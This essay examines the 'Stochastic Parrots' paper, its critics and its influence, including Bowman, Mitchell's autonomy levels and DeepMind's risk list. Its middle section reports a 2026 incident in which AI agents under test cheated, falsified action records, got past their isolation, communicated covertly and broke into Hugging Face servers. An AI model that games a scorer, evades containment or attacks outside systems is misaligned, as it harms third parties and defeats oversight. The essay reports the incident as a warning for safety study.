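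The chess program is harmless because its search covers only legal moves, so it has no way to stop its owner from closing the laptop. To be dangerous, a system needs actions that affect the world outside the game, and it has to represent enough of that world to choose them well. The critics deny that language models have either a world model or communicative intent, and the first denial is therefore more relevant to the danger. But the experiments on Othello and the streets of Manhattan refute the claim that language models have no world model at all, and a system with a patchy model isn't necessarily safe.

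Developers don't give a language model a formula for scoring situations in the world, so any goal it pursues has to come from somewhere else. Training it to predict text only rewards it for the right next token. But developers turn language models into agents by giving them a task and letting their output trigger actions. They also train them further by rewarding completed tasks, which strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, even if the developers intended something else. Imitation may also contribute, because much of the training text comes from people who were trying to achieve something, and a model that accurately predicts the next line of someone's plan has produced a usable next step.

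### Bowman's case against underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, a language-processing researcher at New York University, argues that understating what language models can do is risky. He wrote the paper for colleagues who were reacting against hype. He says they make the mistake of "underclaiming", or implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

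Some of Bowman's examples are about outdated evidence. In 2017 two researchers added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, which fooled software but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 on one version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, yet papers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in current systems. Bowman also looked at ten analyses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

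Bowman criticises "Stochastic Parrots" for citing, as evidence that language models do not understand, results from tests whose questions were filtered by weak models. This is a milder version of a method some researchers use to build hard tests, which is to choose questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose a pupil answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and her teacher makes a new test from the other five. She may well score zero, but that would be little evidence of what she knows. Bowman objects that the milder filtering can still distort scores by any amount. His objection doesn't apply to Niven and Kao's test, because they balanced the telltale words instead of selecting questions that a model had failed.

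Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument about form under some common definitions of meaning, but he points out that it gives no basis for predicting how well a model performs a task that takes place entirely in text. A translation program that consulted a detailed internal model of the world for every sentence would still count as working without meaning if it had built that model from text alone.

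He sees two dangers in underclaiming. The first is to people whom AI already harms. If a company finds that its software for screening job applicants works well for its purposes, it has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the software doesn't understand language. It may ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the software is biased. Researchers who share the 2021 paper's priorities therefore have their own reason to describe capabilities accurately.

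The second danger is that nobody prepares for stronger systems. Bowman reviews several arguments that such systems could be catastrophic, and considers none of them conclusive. One concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things along the way, such as computing power, money or influence. A system with a harmless goal could therefore take dangerous steps towards it. Bowman adds that this also applies to systems that interact with people only through text.

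Bender has since challenged the evidence for such capabilities. In a footnote about a 2023 interview with Bowman, she argues that people infer them from scores on a limited set of test questions. She considers the claims unsupported without a theory of how a system beats chance. In the same article, she cites Raji and colleagues, who collected cases of AI systems that failed to do what their sellers promised. Some were given tasks that no software could do. Overclaiming can therefore hurt people as well, and Bowman agrees that hype leads to reckless use.

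Bender is right that a test score may not carry over to other situations, but her demand for a theory is too strict. People sensibly took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it reliably relieved pain. The same demand would also rule out confident claims about what models can't do. Besides, test scores are no longer the only evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

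OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a given program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

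The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task. They had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. OpenAI had never switched that check on, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate, for example by swapping in easier target programs or falsifying the record of their actions. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They were less interested in stealing answers, partly because many had already concluded that their tasks had none.

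This behaviour meets the same criterion as the chess program's, because the agents tried another approach when one failed. The agent that organised much of the cheating research pursued the attack in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It appeared to drop the attack when other agents found no connection, although its run ended soon afterwards. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack took part in it.

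The agents were also misaligned. They were instructed to use only the specified weakness, but they attacked a company to get a passing score. Harmful behavior in pursuit of a harmless goal is much what the argument about instrumental convergence predicts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, including access to shared computers and passwords.

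Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has also described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and breaking into the company's own systems after the period that METR examined. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on other AI agents to read most of them. METR warns that the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and may have made the attack look more coordinated than it was. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR writes that no unexplained removal was important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,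 reasoning*, objected to the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that plane crash investigators get.

The agents' aims mostly concerned one test, so the case also doesn't show them seeking power for its own sake. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The setting encouraged the behaviour too, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and many had no legitimate way to succeed.

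Nobody outside OpenAI has established how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair, since the agents did real damage for a narrow goal.

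### Responsibility and imitation

The people who built and ran the agents are responsible for what happened, as critics in the tradition of the 2021 paper would insist. Bender argues that automation makes accountability harder to trace but does not remove it. She cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 identified four reasons for the difficulty: many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, everybody accepts bugs as normal, and people are tempted to blame the computer.

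METR's timeline supports this argument. In late June, OpenAI's agents had already gained administrator access to an internal system and were leaving messages there. After the system failed on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found other ways to communicate. OpenAI made the decision to restart, but the timeline also shows why it needed to ask what its agents were trying to achieve, since closing one channel didn't help much while they still had a use for another.

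A second objection is that talk of motives misdescribes a machine that imitates people. Bender writes that readers of fluent text can't help "imagining a mind that isn't there". One agent greeted the message board with "We've found other agents!" An excited person might write that, but it doesn't show that the agent felt excited.

The objection also weakens the part of METR's evidence about motive that comes from the agents' written reasoning, because a model's account of itself can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by the school method when it had used a different one. The agents' actions are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. For example, some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

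The attack was real even though the model learned it from people. A program that imitated a skilled burglar well enough to get through unfamiliar doors would still be able to steal. In *From LLM to LDM* (2025), Amar Lakel grants that models don't understand as people do and argues that the remaining risk comes from "an agent that functions" rather than a tool that malfunctions. Lakel is mainly concerned with how such systems influence public debate, but the point applies at least as well to a break-in.

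### From parrots to flocks

In 2026, Eryk Salvaggio proposed the term "stochastic flocks" to replace the parrot metaphor when writing about agents. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) explains the term as a response to the move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work together. Salvaggio still accepts the original description of language models. He writes in Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* that "the frame holds", although the systems can now write code and keep rewriting it until it works.

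In "On Flocks", Salvaggio gives reasons for the change that are partly about persuasion. When he defended the parrot metaphor to a room of people who design agents, he concluded that many stop listening as soon as they hear it. Bender replied that the hostility is connected to misogyny, and Salvaggio agreed. She asked him to consider what a privilege it is to be able to walk away from it. She also questioned his opening claim that AI technology is "advancing", and asked what he thought the systems could do that "Stochastic Parrots" had said they couldn't. He answered that they produce text, code or images, which are sometimes what the user asked for.

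Salvaggio argues that serious criticism of AI never depended on the systems being useless. He lists five problems with agents: poor software, technical failures that compound one another, unclear accountability, a habit of treating every problem as a computing problem, and growing extraction and waste. Capable agents could make any of these worse, but the list doesn't include agents that effectively pursue an unwanted goal.

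Compounding failures can't fully explain the break-in, because the hundreds of agents divided up the work and converged on one target. If they had simply made mistakes and passed them on, their efforts should have scattered. A flock of starlings is a better image for this than a parrot, since starlings turn together although no bird understands the shape they make. But the agents also had organisers, and for a time one of them gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.

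### Mitchell's case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors of "Stochastic Parrots", has argued that agents become more dangerous as people give them more control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its situation in an environment it can't fully predict. They distinguish five levels:

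| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | When the program takes which path | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
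| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, including what new code to write and run | Nothing |

At the lowest level, an email assistant might only display a draft. A multi-step version could decide which messages to answer and when to stop, using functions its developers supplied. A fully autonomous one could write a new program to reach an account nobody connected it to. Mitchell and her co-authors do not want developers to build systems at that level.

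They reached this conclusion by collecting claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news reports, and sorting them under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as autonomy increases. Some risks come from the language model and exist at every level of autonomy. A model that gets facts wrong can put an error in a draft email, but in a multi-step agent one error can lead to the next. Other risks grow because the agent can do more. For example, an agent that can make payments from a bank account can also empty it. Trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to believe the errors of a system that is usually right.

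Safety is their main concern. They argue that actions that seem safe individually may combine in harmful ways, and they compare this to instrumental convergence and the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An agent might also create a process that gets around a safeguard, since people can write safeguards only for what they foresee.

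Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless doubt that these systems are agents in the philosophical sense. Philosophers usually explain intentional action by beliefs, desires and reasons, and AI systems are not known to have such mental states. They therefore see no special value in machine agency that could offset the added risk. Their argument is a counterexample to the inference that a system can't be dangerous if it is only a parrot, because they doubt that the system has intentions and still consider it dangerous.

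This is a change of emphasis for Mitchell. TIME's earlier profile, *Margaret Mitchell*, placed her among those who think that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of the end of the world helps the companies selling it. The 2025 paper doesn't predict the end of the world either, and many of its risks don't involve misalignment. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The computers were wrong but weren't pursuing a goal, and people could still overrule them.

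Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy, but they don't measure it. They also say that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which is hard to reconcile with their own lists, where agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. Their argument is stronger when they suggest that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They give the same reply to people who hope that AGI will solve problems such as hunger and climate change, saying that if anyone builds it, people should keep some control over it.

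Mitchell and her three co-authors, all then at Hugging Face, define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". That line has become harder to apply because agents now routinely write and run new code, so much depends on whether they exceed their constraints. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face 17 months after the paper, and had told them which methods to use, but they got around the isolation and ignored the instructions. An agent's level of autonomy can therefore rise after its developers have set it. Mitchell and her co-authors had called for ways to verify that agents stay within their limits and can't override them.

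## How far did the paper direct other people's attention?

By 2025 "Stochastic Parrots" had over 8,000 citations, according to *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview that Bender and colleagues published that year. An undated copy of the paper's page on the publisher's website shows the numbers 493 and 216,683. These appear to be its citations and downloads up to then, which would be about 440 downloads for every citation.

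A citation count includes people who build on a paper, attack it or credit it with something it doesn't contain. Kempt and Lavie cite "Stochastic Parrots" to argue that researchers should drop the metaphor. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development cited it on the risks of "human-competitive" systems, which the paper's authors don't believe exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, cite it for a critique of longtermism. The paper contains no such critique, although its authors objected to longtermism two years later, in their reply to the pause letter.

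### DeepMind's list of risks

The clearest trace of the paper in a document meant to guide other people's research comes from DeepMind, a sister company of Google at the time. In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas. DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), names "Stochastic Parrots" as one of three earlier works on which this list builds. The list covers most of the paper's concerns:

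| Concern in "Stochastic Parrots" | Place in the list by Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Environmental cost, "the first consideration" | Sixth area, mainly the cost of running models |
| Stereotypes and abuse learned from web text | First area |
| Personal information in the training data | Second area |
| People who trust a system because it seems human | Fifth area |
| People who want plausible text in order to deceive | Fourth area |
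| Benefits that go to some groups and not others | Sixth area |

Weidinger and colleagues didn't put the environment first, although their six areas aren't ranked. They left harms from training models to other researchers and mentioned training's effect on the environment only briefly, citing "Stochastic Parrots" among others.

They also didn't fully share the paper's view of what models can do. They come close to it on misinformation, writing that the statistical methods behind language models are poorly suited to distinguishing correct from incorrect information. But their list of risks includes a model correctly inferring private facts about somebody, which it couldn't do by repeating its training text. The list also includes people using models to write code for viruses or weapon systems, whereas Bender and her co-authors had assumed that users would treat dangerous knowledge from a model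 as "not credible".

Weidinger and colleagues also left out misaligned systems, but explained that they were excluding risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. They referred readers to other work, including the paper on misaligned language agents by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues. Zac Kenton co-wrote both papers. DeepMind was dividing up the work, so the omission is poor evidence that the view of language models as parrots had persuaded anyone there to ignore misalignment.

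DeepMind began the project in autumn 2020, months before "Stochastic Parrots" appeared at a conference. Abeba Birhane, another of the list's authors, had co-written the passage about beauty and cruelty that Bender and her co-authors quote when discussing biased training data. Some of the agreement between the two documents may therefore come from research that both groups already knew.

DeepMind's announcement also presented Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 60 percent more than GPT-3. Bender and her co-authors had asked researchers to look beyond ever larger models. Rae and colleagues announced a third paper, about a design that takes less energy to train and makes it easier to trace a model's output to its training text. The design addresses two complaints in "Stochastic Parrots", though the announcement doesn't say that they inspired it. DeepMind evidently found "Stochastic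 Parrots" useful for listing risks, but it kept building larger models.

### Stanford, energy reports and policy

Researchers at Stanford had published a report in August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2021), which they hoped would frame discussion of large models, from their technical basis to their effects on society. The name "foundation models" suggests something to build on, without the distrust implied by "parrot", and the report's conclusion describes these models as the beginning of a "paradigm shift". DeepMind also named this report as a source for its list. A later author who worried about bias or energy use could have picked up the concern from Stanford, DeepMind, "Stochastic Parrots" or OpenAI's own chapter on GPT-3's risks.

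Rules about documentation are also hard to trace to the paper. "Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to document their training data and report their energy use, but Bender and colleagues wrote that on energy they were "echoing a line of recent work". A later rule that requires energy reporting could owe as much to that earlier work as to theirs. Luccioni and colleagues found that voluntary energy reporting peaked only a year after the paper, so it gives little sign of a lasting effect.

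On policy, Roytburg and Miller claim that international reports on AI safety concentrate on control and extinction and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness and ignores long-term catastrophe. This contrast may be too simple. Their example of a safety report, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, lists Emma Strubell among its many authors, and "Stochastic Parrots" took its main energy figures from her work. Researchers can bring a concern into a policy document even if nobody cites the paper that made the concern famous.

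In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), Timnit Gebru said that American AI companies and their friends tell lawmakers to stop listening to the people who talk about stochastic parrots, because the models have changed. If she is right, the companies think that some lawmakers have been listening. But Gebru is a party to this dispute, and her account doesn't identify a law that "Stochastic Parrots" changed.

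### The paper or the news about it?

Google's attempt to stop the paper made it famous before most people could read it. In spring 2021, VentureBeat's *researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models* covered a new DeepMind study of language agents and called "Stochastic Parrots" the best-known paper on the subject. "Stochastic Parrots" had come out only the month before, so other researchers had hardly had time to build on it.

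The dispute isn't entirely separate from the paper's influence, since Google was reacting to what the paper said. But a citation count doesn't show whether people cited the paper because its argument convinced them, because they wanted to support Gebru, or because it was the best-known reference on the subject. Comparing the paper with a similar one that caused no scandal would help separate the effect of its argument from that of the publicity. One candidate is Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues' 2021 summary of the GPT-3 workshop, which covers some of the same risks.

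ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, was a second source of publicity. In *Media*, Bender lists one radio appearance for 2021, four for 2022 and eight for 2023. If the dispute at Google had been the main reason for the interest, 2021 should have been a busier year. The list is selective and measures interest in Bender, who was by then commenting on many other things. Still, it suggests that ChatGPT brought a great deal of attention to the metaphor, which was already nearly two years old.

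### How far apart do ethics and safety researchers work?

The paper might also have discouraged researchers who study bias from working with those who study misalignment. To measure how far apart the two groups are, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove papers that didn't belong. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

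They then looked at who had written papers with whom, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. That number means little without a baseline. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 had written only about safety and 1,003 only about ethics. If these 2,236 specialists had chosen their co-authors at random, the share of collaborations within a field would have been about

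$$\left(\frac{1233}{2236}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1003}{2236}\right)^2 \approx 0.51.$$

The separation is therefore real, but it applies to only about half of the researchers. Another 2,328 authors, 51 percent of those with at least two papers, had used terms from both lists, although a single stray term was enough to put someone in this mixed group.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. Of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 58 percent run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. But the figure was still 53 percent when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this dependence would be expected in any field where a few people write a great many papers. The lengths of the chains are better evidence of separation, since only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics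 pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

The study can't show that "Stochastic Parrots" contributed to the gap, because its data start in 2020 and include almost nothing from before the paper. The gap also has older causes. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers who worried about human extinction, and ethics research to critical theory and the study of technology in society. DeepMind's list is a small example of the opposite effect, since Birhane and Kenton worked on it together and it credits the paper. A version of the list, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, appeared in 2022 at the conference that had published "Stochastic Parrots" the year before (Kasirzadeh, 2022).

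### Does worry about one risk crowd out another?

Bender and Alex Hanna have argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an essay of theirs for this claim and tests it in three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another five about its immediate harms, and a third five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various risks on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how serious they would be.

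Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It had no consistent effect on their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, it lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests ($p = 0.051$). In the third and largest experiment, it raised the rating by 0.11 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

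This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, which assumes that a person can only worry so much, but it doesn't cover institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open how talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A funding agency with a fixed budget has to choose between projects even if its staff worry about all the risks.

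The institutional version of the claim is that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which made people more worried about existential risk. They grant that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. But it remains to be shown that these executives owe their prominence to talk of existential risk.

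For "Stochastic Parrots", the more relevant question is whether attention to immediate harms reduces concern about powerful systems. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer it, because one group read only about immediate harms and they asked everyone about catastrophic risks, but their article reports no such test. The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers gives a slight hint that the answer is no, because the groups more affected by present harms were also more worried about catastrophe.

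### From "an LM" to "AI"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" became much better known than the paper's arguments. Bender said in the 2024 interview that she and her co-authors had felt they were on "thin ice" with the passage that introduces it. In late 2020, most language models were components of larger systems such as speech recognisers, whereas the passage is about people reading text that a model has composed. Two years later, millions of people were reading such text, and the phrase was already available to describe the models that produced it.

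The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". Companies and products took the name. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender complained that people who identified with AI heard the phrase as an insult and that some then used it against other people, which she considers dehumanising. When interviewers asked whether she felt like a pirate queen whose parrot was out doing its work or an ornithologist trying to recapture an invasive species, she chose the pirate queen.

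The phrase has also come to be used more broadly. In 2021 it described "an LM". Bender's list of press coverage includes a March 2023 headline in the Italian newspaper La Repubblica that quotes her calling ChatGPT "only a parrot". By July 2025, a headline from the Swiss broadcaster RTS quoted her as saying that AI is a stochastic parrot without the ability to reason. Editors choose and shorten such quotations, so the wording may not be exactly hers. But anyone who knows only the headline will take the phrase as a verdict on AI in general, a reading Margaret Mitchell has rejected. Eryk Salvaggio, who defends the metaphor, admits in *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026) that he is increasingly "disoriented" about what the paper claims and what people say it claims.

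Kempt and Lavie worry that the metaphor weakens demand for regulation. They point out that a model's speech can be fundamentally different from a person's without being worse, a distinction the metaphor tends to blur. Their worry is reasonable about people who have only heard the phrase, but they offer no data. An experiment could test this by describing the same system to some people as a parrot and to others in neutral terms, then asking both groups how strictly governments should regulate it.

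Gebru at least doesn't fit the prediction, because she calls models stochastic parrots and also wants stricter rules. She told 澎湃新闻 that the additions developers have made since GPT-3 don't change the underlying mechanism, so models are still stochastic parrots. Asked about the voluntary safety standards AI companies had signed at the White House, she said that everyone should be afraid of the lack of real regulation, not of a fictional "existential risk". Her main example of a stochastic parrot was an American military AI system that reportedly mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Officers were preparing to board the ship when they discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru said that such systems should not be used in military decisions without thorough testing.

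Her concern does not extend to systems that pursue unwanted goals. She said that OpenAI had trained its models to exploit weaknesses and then failed to isolate them properly, and that it was absurd to present the Hugging Face break-in as a powerful AI out of control. She is right about the isolation. But the agents also ignored an instruction to use one specified weakness, and a company that looks only at its network security won't learn why. In this case, the view of models as parrots seems to shift an expert critic's worry from the system's aims to its maker's negligence, without reducing it.

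### Who bears the cost

Ray and Guest (2026) argue in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* that critics of language models have split into two groups. Some use the parrot metaphor to dismiss the models and deflate hype, while others treat each new capability as a reason to revise their criticism. Ray and Guest think both groups overlook what matters, and would rather ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost".

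They apply this question to thinking, education and labour. If a student hands in an essay that a model wrote, for example, the quality of the essay doesn't show what the student lost by not thinking it through. On labour, they are concerned about who loses tasks to AI, especially mental and caring work that societies have traditionally left to women. They want to keep the parrot metaphor but use it precisely, to specify what people give up when they delegate such work to a system that matches statistical patterns.

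The paper's question of who AI harms remains worth asking however good the models become. But answering it requires an accurate view of what the models can do, because the harms depend on that. A translation program may put many translators out of work if it translates well, but few if it produces nonsense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could harm a company outside the test because they were skilled at breaking into computers. Anyone asking who AI harms therefore has good reason to include the harms from misaligned systems.

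### What can be shown about influence

The paper's influence is easiest to show where something appeared in it first. The best example is the phrase "stochastic parrot", since everyone who applies it to a language model is using the paper's words, whether or not they have read it. DeepMind's acknowledgement is direct evidence that the company used the paper for an important list of risks, although it had started work before the paper came out and might have produced much the same list without it.

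The case that "Stochastic Parrots" changed research priorities is weaker. OpenAI's researchers had already written about bias, misuse and energy use in 2020. The paper's most distinctive priority was to consider environmental impact first, and DeepMind's researchers didn't adopt it. The paper could plausibly have encouraged young researchers to work on present harms, or its central metaphor could have made some readers stop taking capable AI seriously. To establish either, someone would have to ask researchers why they chose their subjects, or compare readers' beliefs before and after they encountered the metaphor.
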